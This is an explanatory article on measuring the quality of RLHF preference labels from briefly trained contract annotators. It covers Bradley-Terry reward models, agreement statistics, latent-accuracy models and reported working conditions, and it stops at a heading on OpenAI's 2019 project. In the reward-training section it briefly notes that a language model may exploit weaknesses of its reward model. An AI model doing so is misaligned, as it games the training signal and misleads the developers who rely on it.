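# Label quality from briefly trained contract annotators in human feedback for AI

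## What a feedback label is and how its quality is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. An annotator reads two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the best one. Developers collect many thousands of these labels and use them to train a model to give the kind of answer annotators prefer. Some labels come from staff annotators, who are researchers or employees of the organisation that designed the task. Most come from contract annotators. Developers hire them by the hour or the task, usually through a vendor, and they begin paid work after hours or days of training.

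The contract annotators' labels may be worse, but testing this requires a measure of label quality. The two common measures are how often annotators agree with each other and how often they match an answer that someone has declared correct. Both are simple to compute, but people can easily misinterpret the results.

### How comparisons train a model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. The developer first fine-tunes a language model on good answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of model answers, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score well. Developers ask for comparisons because many people can tell which of two answers is better,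 even though few can write an ideal one on demand.

In one of the survey's examples, a user asked who the president of South Africa is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records only that preference, not the reason for it or how much better the answer was.

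To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have the same score, annotators should be equally likely to prefer either. A gap of 1 between the scores means that they should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of −log σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. If the reward model already scores one answer 2 points higher, a label that agrees has a loss of 0.13, while one that disagrees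 has a loss of 2.13. Training shifts the scores to reduce that larger loss, so a careless label that contradicts a clear case moves the scores in the wrong direction.

The reward model then stands in for the annotators. The language model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model).

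The distance is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and τ sets its weight. As Liu and colleagues explain, without this penalty the language model may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. Annotators do not need to look at the answers at this stage. The language model learns to satisfy whatever the reward model has learned from the comparisons, including any mistakes. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but they depend on the same labels.

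### Who the annotators are, and how long they train

Developers still use people for this work in 2026. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of answers. A Vietnamese summary of that reporting, Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, gives the rating scale as 1 to 7 and says one annotator found that the guidelines changed often and were sometimes hard to reconcile. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

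Some OpenAI projects are bigger, with more than ten thousand workers, according to an internal document that Cox (2026) obtained and described in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Mercor, one of the main vendors, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* reports that the hiring firm Deel counts more than 70,000 people training AI systems across over 600 organisations, 58% of them in the United States.

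Contract annotators have very different backgrounds. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* describes how Mercor recruits psychiatrists and litigators as well as "generalists" who check AI search output for errors. Financial Express' *Meet Noida’s ghost workers training the AI machine* describes 19-year-olds straight from school in Noida, outside Delhi, who rate chatbot answers for tone and accuracy, among other labelling jobs. A finding about one group of contract annotators may not hold for another.

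Annotators' training time is harder to establish, because vendors work under non-disclosure agreements and most of the evidence comes from annotators themselves. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend, a mathematics and philosophy student, who signed up with Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. The friend completed two hours of unpaid onboarding and a one-hour webinar before starting paid work writing and correcting mathematical reasoning. A communications specialist who spoke to the Turkish news site bianet described her onboarding as steep, isolating and without human guidance. The rubrics kept changing afterwards, and she left after little more than two months. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli said that annotators mostly train themselves, in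 their own time and at their own expense.

The broadest evidence is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of technology workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Of the respondents, 15% called their training highly effective, 49% moderately effective and 36% not effective. The report's headline figure is that 87% regularly get tasks they aren't adequately trained for. That appears to count everyone except the 13% who answered "never", including people who get such tasks about once a month. Under a stricter reading of "regularly", the figure is 46%, which combines the 20% who said several times a day and the 26% who said several times a week.

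Time limits may matter as much as training. In the same survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks for that reason. The tasks they completed were therefore not a representative sample of the queue, and were probably easier on average. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian report on an annotator of Google's Gemini models whose time limit was cut from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of roughly 500 words, sometimes more. Until late 2024, Google encouraged its annotators to skip specialised content they lacked the expertise to judge. Since then, AWU-CWA and TechEquity write, it has told them to rate the parts they understand.

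This evidence suggests that short, self-directed training and tight time limits are common in the trade, but it cannot show how common. The union and its partner recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances, and the sample mixes annotators of chatbot answers with search raters, writers and content moderators. The press accounts rely on a handful of mostly anonymous people. None of the accounts includes measurements of the labels or a comparable survey of staff, who may also find their instructions confusing.

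Selection and discarding may limit the damage from poor preparation. Vendors select annotators as well as train them, and Mercor publicly claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to bianet. Buyers also discard work, so the worst labels of a new project may never reach a model. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the buyer throws out much of the first batches while goals and methods settle.

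### Agreement

The cheapest check on labels is to give the same items to two annotators. Their agreement rate, A, is the share of items they label the same way. If they judge 200 comparisons and agree on 146, A is 73%.

That number flatters them, because two people tossing coins would match on about half the items. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

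κ = (A − E) / (1 − E).

E is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Multiplying the two annotators' shares for each label and adding up the products gives E. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

Krippendorff's alpha, which the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed for content analysis, starts from disagreement:

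α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Krippendorff's alpha calculates the chance level from all the annotators' labels pooled together, so it works with more than two annotators and with items that some of them skipped. It can also weight disagreements by size. On a 1-to-7 scale with squared distances, a 6 against a 7 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 7 counts as 36, while plain kappa treats both as equal mismatches.

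The table covers two invented tasks with 200 items each. In one, annotators choose the better of two answers. In the other, they mark single answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and most answers are acceptable.

| | Which answer is better? | Is this answer acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "first" / "acceptable" | 73 | 140 |
| Both choose "second" / "unacceptable" | 73 | 6 |
| Only annotator 1 chooses "first" / "acceptable" | 27 | 27 |
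| Only annotator 2 chooses "first" / "acceptable" | 27 | 27 |
| Agreement rate | 73% | 73% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.46 | 0.02 |

For comparisons the correction is easy to do in one's head. Software can shuffle the order of the two answers, so each annotator should pick "first" about half the time, and E is then one half. Putting that into the formula gives

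κ = (A − ½) / (1 − ½) = 2A − 1,

so 73% agreement is a kappa of 0.46. In the acceptability task the same 73% is worth almost nothing, since two people who each said "acceptable" to a random five answers in six would do about as well. Kappas from tasks with different label mixes are therefore poor guides to which group of annotators was more careful.

The usual thresholds for agreement scores also don't apply well to feedback labels. Krippendorff suggested 0.8 as the level for firm conclusions in content analysis, where a codebook defines each category. Annotators would have to agree on 90% of balanced comparisons to reach 0.8.

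### Accuracy and hidden test items

Accuracy is the share of an annotator's labels that match a reference label, which is treated as correct and often comes from staff or a subject expert. A standard way to track it is to mix hidden test items, whose answers the vendor already knows, into the queue. They look like any other items, so the annotator cannot single them out for extra care. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's interviews, an annotator at the vendor Telus said that his employer scored him every week on quality-control tasks, though their report does not specify whether he could recognise them. Another annotator, at GlobalLogic, had to reach 97% accuracy using guidance documents that did not cover the range of answers to be rated.

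Test scores are noisy when there are few items. An annotator who is right 80% of the time will usually score between about 69% and 91% on a set of 50, so a ten-point gap between two people on one such set is weak evidence that one is more accurate. Test items also tend to be clear-cut, because someone has to be able to vouch for their answers, so an annotator who does well on them may do badly on the rest of the queue.

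The reference labels themselves can be wrong. A former Outlier annotator with business expertise told the same interviewers that a reviewer without that expertise had marked their work down. If the reference labels in a two-way choice are right 90% of the time, a flawless annotator scores 90%, so a 97% target rewards annotators who learn to reproduce the reference's mistakes. The accuracy that vendors report is agreement with the reference labels, and how closely it tracks the truth depends on the skill of the person who wrote them.

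### From agreement to accuracy

Often there is no trusted reference and agreement is all anyone has. Under strong assumptions it still yields an estimate of accuracy. Take a choice between two answers, one of which really is better. Annotator 1 picks it with probability p and annotator 2 with probability q, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. They agree when both are right, which has probability pq. They also agree when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to pick, and that has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). So

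A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

A little algebra turns this into 2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1). For balanced comparisons the left side is kappa, so kappa is the product of the two annotators' margins over guessing. If the annotators are equally good, p = q and

p = ½ (1 + √(2A − 1)).

With A = 72%, 2A − 1 is 0.44, its square root is 0.663, and p comes out at about 83%. An agreement rate that looks poor can thus go with fairly good annotators, because each of the two contributes errors to it. (The equation has another solution, 17%, for a pair who are both usually wrong. Agreement alone cannot rule that out.)

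This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal skill, because the two annotators would also agree 72% of the time if one were perfect and the other were right on 72% of items. Adding a third annotator makes it possible to estimate each one's accuracy separately, because three pairs give three equations. Suppose annotator 1 agrees with each of the other two on 72% of items, while those two agree with each other on only 66%. Then annotator 1 is right about 89% of the time and the others about 78%. Agreement between contract annotators and staff is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has also measured agreement within each group.

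The assumption most likely to be false is that the annotators make errors independently. Suppose that in 20 of 100 comparisons the worse answer is longer and more confident, and both annotators always choose it. On the other 80, each is right 90% of the time, independently. They will agree on about 86% of the items, and the formula will give an accuracy of 92%, but their real accuracy is 72%. In general, shared errors raise the agreement rate by twice the covariance of the two annotators' errors without raising accuracy. Such errors can come from a mistake in the guidelines or from items that are hard for everyone.

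Annotators who consult a chatbot are another likely source of shared errors. One contractor told Cox that people on the projects use AI "all the time" and lose their jobs over it. Two annotators who put the same question to the same chatbot will tend to agree, right or wrong, so a check based on agreement will rate them highly. Human reviewers have to catch them, but according to one internal document, reviewers may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern of a person's work.

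Carelessness is much easier to detect from agreement. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Someone who chooses at random will agree with any colleague on half of a balanced set. Someone who picks the worse answer 80% of the time will agree with an 83%-accurate colleague on only about 30%. Either annotator would stand out if the vendor also gave enough of their items to someone else.

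The formula also assumes that one answer is better, but much of RLHF exists for cases where that is doubtful. Lambert says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, and the lecture gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. If 70% of people prefer one of the poems, two annotators drawn at random will agree 58% of the time, and the formula converts that 58% into an "accuracy" of 70%. This figure is just the share of people with the majority taste, and the other 30% have made no mistake. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this kind of split, so agreement between annotators can be low even when a reward model describes the population perfectly.

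### Ties

Two studies can report different agreement rates for labels of the same quality because they handled ties differently. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, on which annotators can call two answers about equal, with an eight-point scale that has no midpoint and so forces a choice, which Anthropic used for its early Claude models. Whichever scale they use, developers usually then reduce each rating to which answer won. Two annotators who answer 4 and 5 on the eight-point scale therefore count as disagreeing, though their opinions barely differ, while two who answer 1 and 4 count as agreeing.

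Suppose two annotators label 100 comparisons and may each call a tie. They pick the same answer on 50, pick opposite answers on 14, and both call a tie on 10. On the other 26, one calls a tie and the other picks an answer. If a tie counts as a third label, they agree on 60%. If a tie against a pick counts as half an agreement, agreement is 73%. If the analyst drops every comparison that either annotator called a tie, 64 are left and agreement is 78%. If the interface had offered no tie option and each annotator had chosen at random wherever they would have called a tie, agreement would be about 68%.

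Correcting for chance removes only some of this spread. With the answers in balanced order, kappa is 0.39 when ties count as a third label and 0.36 when annotators must choose. Dropping the ties raises it to 0.56, because this removes the items the annotators found hardest to separate. The implied accuracy of the same two people reading the same answers also rises, from 80% with forced choices to about 88% with ties dropped. If an organisation let its staff call ties and then dropped them, but made contract annotators choose every time, it would find a ten-point gap in agreement between two equally skilled groups.

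## How item difficulty and annotator experience distort a comparison

In an invented example, an organisation checks 1,000 labels from its contract annotators and 1,000 from its staff annotators. The contract annotators got 81% right and the staff only 72%. Splitting the items by difficulty changes the picture:

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract annotators | 680 of 800 (85%) | 130 of 200 (65%) | 810 of 1,000 (81%) |
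| Staff annotators | 176 of 200 (88%) | 544 of 800 (68%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |

Staff scored 3 points higher than the contract annotators on both easy and hard items. They scored 9 points lower overall because 80% of their items were hard, compared with 20% of the contract annotators' items. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. With an even mix of easy and hard items, staff would have scored 78% and the contract annotators 75%.

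In practice, annotators label different mixes of easy and difficult items. Managers send difficult items to people they trust, and annotators who are short of time skip tasks, probably the slow, difficult ones first. The bias can also favour staff, for example if they label only a small set of clear-cut test items.

### The same items for both groups

The most reliable fix is for both groups to label the same items without seeing each other's answers. A gap in accuracy then cannot come from a difference in items. Shared items also make the estimate more precise. Suppose a staff annotator and a contract annotator label the same 400 items. Only the staff annotator is right on 52 of them, and only the contract annotator is right on 36. The gap is 16 items, or 4 points, with a standard error of 2.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If they had labeled separate sets of 400 items, each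 with the same accuracy as before, the standard error would be 3.0 points.

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assured*, used this design to compare four annotation companies with the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Annotators outlined surgical instruments in video frames of keyhole operations, and every provider received the same frames. About 20% of the Mechanical Turk work was spam, meaning deliberately bad work done to collect the pay, while the companies delivered no spam. Among the remaining images, every company's share without severe errors was more than twice Mechanical Turk's.

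Many things could explain that gap, though the choice of frames cannot. The companies employ their annotators directly, seat them in shared offices and have experienced reviewers correct their work. Review probably explains little of the gap, since the reviewers left most severe errors in place. The crowdworkers were also not beginners. Rädsch and colleagues admitted only people who had completed over 5,000 tasks on the platform, with at least 98% of their work accepted.

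If the groups have already labelled different items, an analyst can still compare them within levels of difficulty, as in the table above. But two levels may be too few. If the staff's hard items were harder than the contract annotators' hard items, the 3-point gap on hard items would understate the staff's lead. And if only staff had labelled hard items, there would be no contract annotators' labels to compare with theirs at that level.

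### A regression with annotators and items

Splitting becomes impractical once experience matters too, because every combination of difficulty and experience needs enough labels from both groups. A mixed-effects logistic regression can handle them together. If P is the probability that a particular annotator labels a particular item correctly, then

log( P / (1 − P) ) = b₀ + b₁ × staff + b₂ × log₂(1 + past labels) + u + v.

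P / (1 − P) is the odds of a correct label, so an accuracy of 75% means odds of 3. The terms on the right have these meanings:

- b₀ is the log-odds for a typical contract annotator with no past labels, on a typical item. A value of 1.1 means 75% accuracy.
- b₁ is the staff's advantage over contract annotators who have given the same number of past labels, on equally difficult items. The variable "staff" is 1 for staff and 0 for everyone else. If b₁ is 0.2, being staff multiplies the odds by 1.22, which turns 75% into about 79%.
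- b₂ is the gain from each doubling of experience. If it is 0.05, an annotator with 1,023 past labels has had ten doublings, and 75% becomes 83%.
- u differs for each annotator. It is how much better or worse they are than others in their group with the same experience.
- v differs for each item. It is how much easier the item is than average.

The last two are random effects. The model treats them as draws from two normal distributions centred on zero and estimates how wide each distribution is. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how people rate offensive text, describes u as the baseline from which each annotator starts. An annotator with only a few labels gets an estimate close to the group's average, which keeps early luck from being mistaken for skill.

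Ignoring differences in accuracy between annotators in the same group makes the gap between groups look more certain than it is. Suppose a study has five staff and five contract annotators, and true accuracy varies within each group with a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error of the gap cannot fall below about 3.8 points however many items each person labels, so a more precise estimate requires more annotators.

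Item difficulty can affect errors more than annotator skill does. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, fitted a model of this kind to labels for 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had each marked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A label counted as an error if it differed from the consensus. An item one standard deviation harder than average roughly doubled the odds of an error, while an annotator one standard deviation worse than average raised them by about a third. Four people are too few to estimate precisely how much annotators vary, but on a task like this one, a group's accuracy could easily depend more on which items it labels than on who is in it.

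If the two groups in the invented example label no items in common, the item term v does not correct the comparison. The model assumes that the two groups' items are equally difficult on average, so it would attribute the extra difficulty of the staff's items to the staff themselves and make b₁ negative. Chew and colleagues warn that item and annotator effects are hard to separate in sparse or unbalanced data, and they recommend having annotators label overlapping items. With some overlap, an analyst can give every item its own fixed term, so that b₁ is estimated only from differences between people who labelled the same item. The equation also assumes that staff have the same advantage, in log-odds, at every level of difficulty. An extra term for staff multiplied by difficulty would relax that assumption.

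### Estimating skill without known answers

This regression needs correct answers, but Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates without them. They were interested in mistakes in patients' records, where nobody knew the true facts. Their model gives each annotator a table with the probability of each label for each possible correct answer. The calculation can start from the majority labels. It estimates each annotator's error rates as if those labels were correct, uses the error rates to recalculate how likely each label is to be correct, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

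The result can overrule a majority, as in an example from Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014). A fifth of the items belong to category 1 and the rest to category 2. Annotators A and B put an item in category 1, and annotator C puts it in category 2. A says "1" for 75% of true 1s but also for 40% of true 2s. B does so for 65% and 30%. C says "2" for 80% of true 2s and only 10% of true 1s. Multiplying the probabilities gives

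truth is 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

truth is 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768.

The probability of category 1 is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three annotators chose it.

Multiplying like this is valid only if the annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. The model also assumes that annotators' behaviour stays constant, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, so it can't account for learning. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the model doesn't account for item difficulty either.

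Ignoring item difficulty undermines the assumption that annotators make errors independently. If two annotators are always right on easy items and right 60% of the time on hard ones, then on an even mix they are 80% accurate and agree on 76% of items. The formula for independent errors would estimate their accuracy at 86% from that agreement. Passonneau and Carpenter report a similar problem in a project where annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones. In the invented example, the Dawid-Skene model would reproduce the reversal because it cannot adjust for staff working on harder items.

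Item response models, which psychologists developed for exams, include difficulty. The simplest is the Rasch model:

P = σ(skill − difficulty),

where σ is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. An annotator with a skill of 1 is right 88% of the time on an item of difficulty −1, 50% of the time at difficulty 1 and 27% at difficulty 2. Fuller versions add a slope for each item, which sets how sharply success depends on skill, and a guessing floor, the chance of being right with no skill at all.

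That 27% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. It means that most annotators at that skill level prefer the worse answer on that item, perhaps because that answer is fluent and its error is well hidden. A model with a guessing floor of 50% would rule out such items, even though they may be the ones a developer most needs to find.

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), proposed a different form, called GLAD:

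P = σ(skill × easiness).

Easiness in GLAD is always positive, and on the hardest items it is close to zero and everyone is guessing. GLAD therefore has no misleading items either, at least for annotators with positive skill. It also assumes that a better annotator's lead shrinks toward zero on the hardest items. Annotators with skills of 2 and 1 are right 88% and 73% of the time at an easiness of 1, a gap of 15 points, but 62% and 56% at an easiness of 0.25, a gap of 6. In the Rasch model, the ratio between their odds of being right is the same on every item. An organisation that sends hard items to its best people expects their lead to persist on those items, and GLAD is a poor way to test this because it assumes the lead shrinks.

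Liu and colleagues describe models of human feedback that multiply the gap between two answers' reward scores by the annotator's reliability, so a pair of answers of nearly equal quality is a hard item. They note that many of these models keep an annotator's reliability constant across prompts, although an annotator may judge answers to some kinds of prompt well and others badly.

Whitehill and colleagues showed the benefit of modelling difficulty in a simulation where fifty annotators labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy. Everyone was right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the images wrong, the Dawid-Skene model 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. The easy images raise the bad annotators' average accuracy to 77%, so a model that doesn't account for difficulty gives them far too much weight on the hard ones.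 The results fit a crowd with about two good annotators among the fifty, an extreme case. The paper gives the reverse ratio, 25 good annotators to each bad one, but majority voting would then almost never fail. The gain was smaller on real labels from Mechanical Turk, where people judged whether 160 smiles showed real enjoyment. GLAD matched expert labels on 78% of the images and majority voting on 72%.

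Item response models recover annotator skill better than item difficulty. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) fitted these models to six datasets with and without the true labels. The skill estimates matched closely on five of the datasets. The difficulty estimates matched less consistently, and the guessing floors matched worst. The datasets averaged between 3 and 51 labels per item, so feedback data with one or two labels per item would probably give even weaker estimates of difficulty.

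Item response models cannot compare two groups that labelled no items in common. In the Rasch model, adding 1 to the skill of every staff annotator and 1 to the difficulty of every item they labelled leaves the predictions unchanged. Exam boards solve this problem by repeating some questions in several versions of a test. Having both groups label a shared set of items solves it in the same way.

### Controlling for experience changes the question

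A manager decides who gets the hard items, so controlling for difficulty gives a fairer comparison of the annotators. But controlling for experience may hide the reason contract annotators are weaker. Suppose that everyone, staff or contract, starts at 70% accuracy and reaches 80% after 2,000 labels. Nearly all the staff passed 2,000 labels long ago, and they average 80%. Most contract annotators leave within months, so at any time many are new, and they average 73%. Adding past labels to the regression reduces the estimated gap, b₁, from 7 points to zero.

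Both figures are correct, but they serve different purposes. A buyer estimating the quality of this contract workforce's labels should use the 7-point gap, because many of the workers will always be new. A buyer considering paying workers to stay longer should use the adjusted gap, which suggests that they would catch up. An analyst can fit the regression with and without the past-labels term and report both results. Reporting only the adjusted gap would make the labels from a high-turnover workforce look better than they are.

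Counts of past labels are also an unreliable measure of experience. A vendor may know how many labels someone has given on its own project but not what they did for other platforms. Thousands of image-tagging tasks may also be poor preparation for judging legal advice.

Experience may change how much difficulty affects label quality. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018) studied 44 computer science students who labelled tweets about a Clinton-Trump debate. The researchers trained small classifiers on each student's labels for either easy or difficult tweets, and treated better predictions as a sign of more reliable labels. Among the students' first 25 tweets, the easy ones produced the better classifier in only 13 of 54 tests, with 31 ties. Among the next 25, they did so in 36 of 54. Beginners may make so many mistakes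 on all tweets that difficulty has little visible effect. The evidence is thin, since all 54 tests reuse labels from the same 44 people and the researchers call the study preliminary. If the pattern is real, the regression also needs a term for experience multiplied by difficulty.

When weaker annotators quit or are fired, a group's average accuracy can rise even if nobody has learned anything. For example, a project might start with 100 annotators whose individual accuracy never changes. Half are right 85% of the time and half 65%, so the average is 75%. If 5 of the better annotators and 40 of the weaker ones have left by the third month, the remaining 55 average 81%, a rise of 6 points.

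A regression on a snapshot of this workforce would make the same mistake, because the people with many past labels are the ones who stayed. The annotator term u helps only if the data cover each person over time, so that their later labels can be compared with their earlier ones. The data should also include people who later left.

Using the screening test as the baseline can also distort a comparison over time. Suppose every annotator is 80% accurate and the vendor drops anyone who gets fewer than 40 of 50 test items right. Those who pass will average about 84% on that test, through luck, and 80% on the next one. An analyst who compared the two tests would conclude that the annotators had got worse.

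When weak annotators leave, the buyer gets better labels from those who remain. This improvement is evidence for screening rather than for training or practice. It also complicates the comparison with staff, who may leave less often. Comparing long-serving contract annotators with all staff may mean comparing the best of one group with the average of the other.

### Why disagreement is a poor measure of difficulty

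To split results by difficulty, an analyst needs a way to tell which items are hard. A common shortcut is to call an item hard if annotators disagree about it. This is circular if the analyst then uses the same labels to compare the groups.

Suppose all items are equally difficult two-way choices, and every annotator, contract or staff, is right 80% of the time. Three contract annotators and one staff annotator label each item independently. The contract annotators' labels are right 98% of the time on items where all three agree, and 60% of the time on items where they split. The staff annotator is right 80% of the time on both sets. If agreement among the contract annotators were taken as a sign that an item is easy, they would seem to do better than staff on easy items and worse on hard ones, even though the items are equally difficult and the groups equally skilled.

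Real studies can have the same problem. In the sentence-pair data, Chew and colleagues found that ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. But they had identified the ambiguous items from patterns in the annotations, so some of that effect comes from how they defined ambiguity. Measurable text features, such as length and the overlap between the two sentences, barely predicted errors. The exception was a negation in only one of the sentences, which raised the odds of an error by 22%, but that effect disappeared once the model included ambiguity.

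Measuring disagreement also fails to identify the items that everyone gets wrong. Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, studied 4,741 abstracts of medical trials in which crowdworkers had highlighted the phrases that described participants, treatments and outcomes. They scored each sentence's difficulty by how badly the crowdworkers' highlighting matched a reference. The correlation between these scores and the crowdworkers' agreement with each other was only 0.34 for participants, 0.30 for treatments and 0.31 for outcomes. Some sentences got the highest difficulty score because every crowdworker had missed the phrase in the reference, so an analyst who judged difficulty by disagreement would have called them easy.

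The true correlations between crowdworker disagreement and difficulty are probably higher. Medical experts had labelled only a separate test set, so the reference labels for these 4,741 abstracts came from a trained model, and some of the phrases that all the crowdworkers appeared to miss were the model's mistakes. On the test set, difficulty scores from the model and from the experts had correlations of 0.57 to 0.71. Correcting for that noise would raise the three correlations to about 0.4 to 0.6, if the model's errors were unrelated to how much the crowdworkers agreed. Even at 0.6, disagreement would account for only about a third of the variation in difficulty.

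Yang and colleagues then tested whether experts should label the hard items. They hired five people with advanced medical training through the freelance site Upwork. These experts relabelled treatments in 1,000 random abstracts and in the 1,000 abstracts with the most sentences a model had predicted would be difficult. The whole exercise cost $3,000. The researchers trained a model on each mix of labels and used F1 to measure how well it found treatments in new abstracts. F1 combines the share of the model's highlighting that was correct with the share of the true phrases it found.

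| Who labelled the training abstracts | F1 |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers only | 65.25 |
| Experts for 1,000 random abstracts, crowdworkers for the rest | 68.34 |
| Experts for the 1,000 hardest, crowdworkers for the rest | 70.33 |
| Experts for both sets, crowdworkers for the rest | 70.60 |

Sending the hard abstracts to experts thus gained 5 points, while sending random ones gained 3. Expert labels for just the 600 hardest abstracts did about as well as expert labels for 1,000 random ones. When the researchers trained models on 1,000 abstracts alone, expert labels beat crowd labels by 8 points on the hard set and 7 on the random set. This is evidence against GLAD's assumption that an expert's lead shrinks on hard items, but it is weak because the study measured trained models rather than the labels themselves. The experts were freelancers, so the study shows the value of medical knowledge rather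 than of being on staff.

An organisation that follows this advice will give its best annotators the hardest items, as in the invented example, and their raw accuracy will then look poor. To compare both groups fairly, it would also have to send a random sample of items to everyone.

### When staff write the reference labels

Accuracy is measured against a reference label, which staff often supply. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describe the medical version of this problem, in which assuming that a senior doctor is always right biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

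The bias can be large. Suppose that staff and contract annotators are all 85% accurate on two-way choices, and one staff annotator's labels are the reference. A contract annotator whose errors are independent of those in the reference will match it on 74.5% of items. Now suppose a shared misreading of the guidelines makes all the staff wrong on the same 10 items in every 100, and they are right on about 94% of the others. They are still 85% accurate, but other staff annotators will match the reference on about 91% of items, 16 points more than the equally accurate contract annotator.

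Using majority labels as the reference has a similar flaw. Walter and Irwig analysed chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, which three readers had checked for thickening of the lining of the lungs. Measured against the majority verdict of all three, the readers missed 15%, 25% and 16% of cases. A model that treats the truth as unknown, like Dawid and Skene's, gave miss rates of 24%, 36% and 25%, though with wide margins of error. Like the estimate from agreement rates, such a model needs at least three readers, because two give only three independent counts, too few to estimate the five unknowns (two error rates for each reader and how common the condition is).

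Shared errors remain even when the staff's labels are no longer treated as correct by default. Walter and Irwig note that two of their three readers may have tended to make the same mistakes, which would make the third look worse than he was. If contract annotators outnumber staff and all misread a guideline in the same way, the model will probably treat their answer as correct and rate the staff as inaccurate.

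The reference used to define an error can change whether items or annotators appear to vary more. In Chew and colleagues' data, annotators reviewed their own answers two months after labelling. When an error meant disagreeing with the consensus, the log-odds of an error varied more across items (standard deviation 0.74) than across annotators (0.30). When an error meant an answer that the annotator rejected on review, the standard deviation was 0.05 across items and 1.19 across annotators.

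A safer reference comes from qualified people outside both groups, who judge each item without knowing who chose which label. They can also make mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same ones as the staff.

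## OpenAI's summarization projects of 2019 and 2020

OpenAI hired contract annotators to judge short summaries in 2019 and again, under much closer supervision, in 2020. Its researchers labelled some of the same items and reported how often they agreed with each other and with the annotators. In 2019 a researcher and an annotator agreed far less often than two researchers did, but in 2020 they agreed about as often. Better training is the obvious explanation, but OpenAI changed much else between the two projects.

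Both projects used models that are now old, versions of GPT-2 in 2019 and versions of GPT-3 with up to 6.7 billion parameters in 2020. In 2020 the annotators read Reddit posts of up to about 400 words and summaries of a sentence or two, which is much less work than checking a 500-word chatbot answer. Other researchers have since built on the 2020 project. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) openly reproduced its finding that larger models gain more from feedback, and *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes reward models trained on Reddit comparisons with high, low and mixed agreement.

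### Freelancers working at speed in 2019

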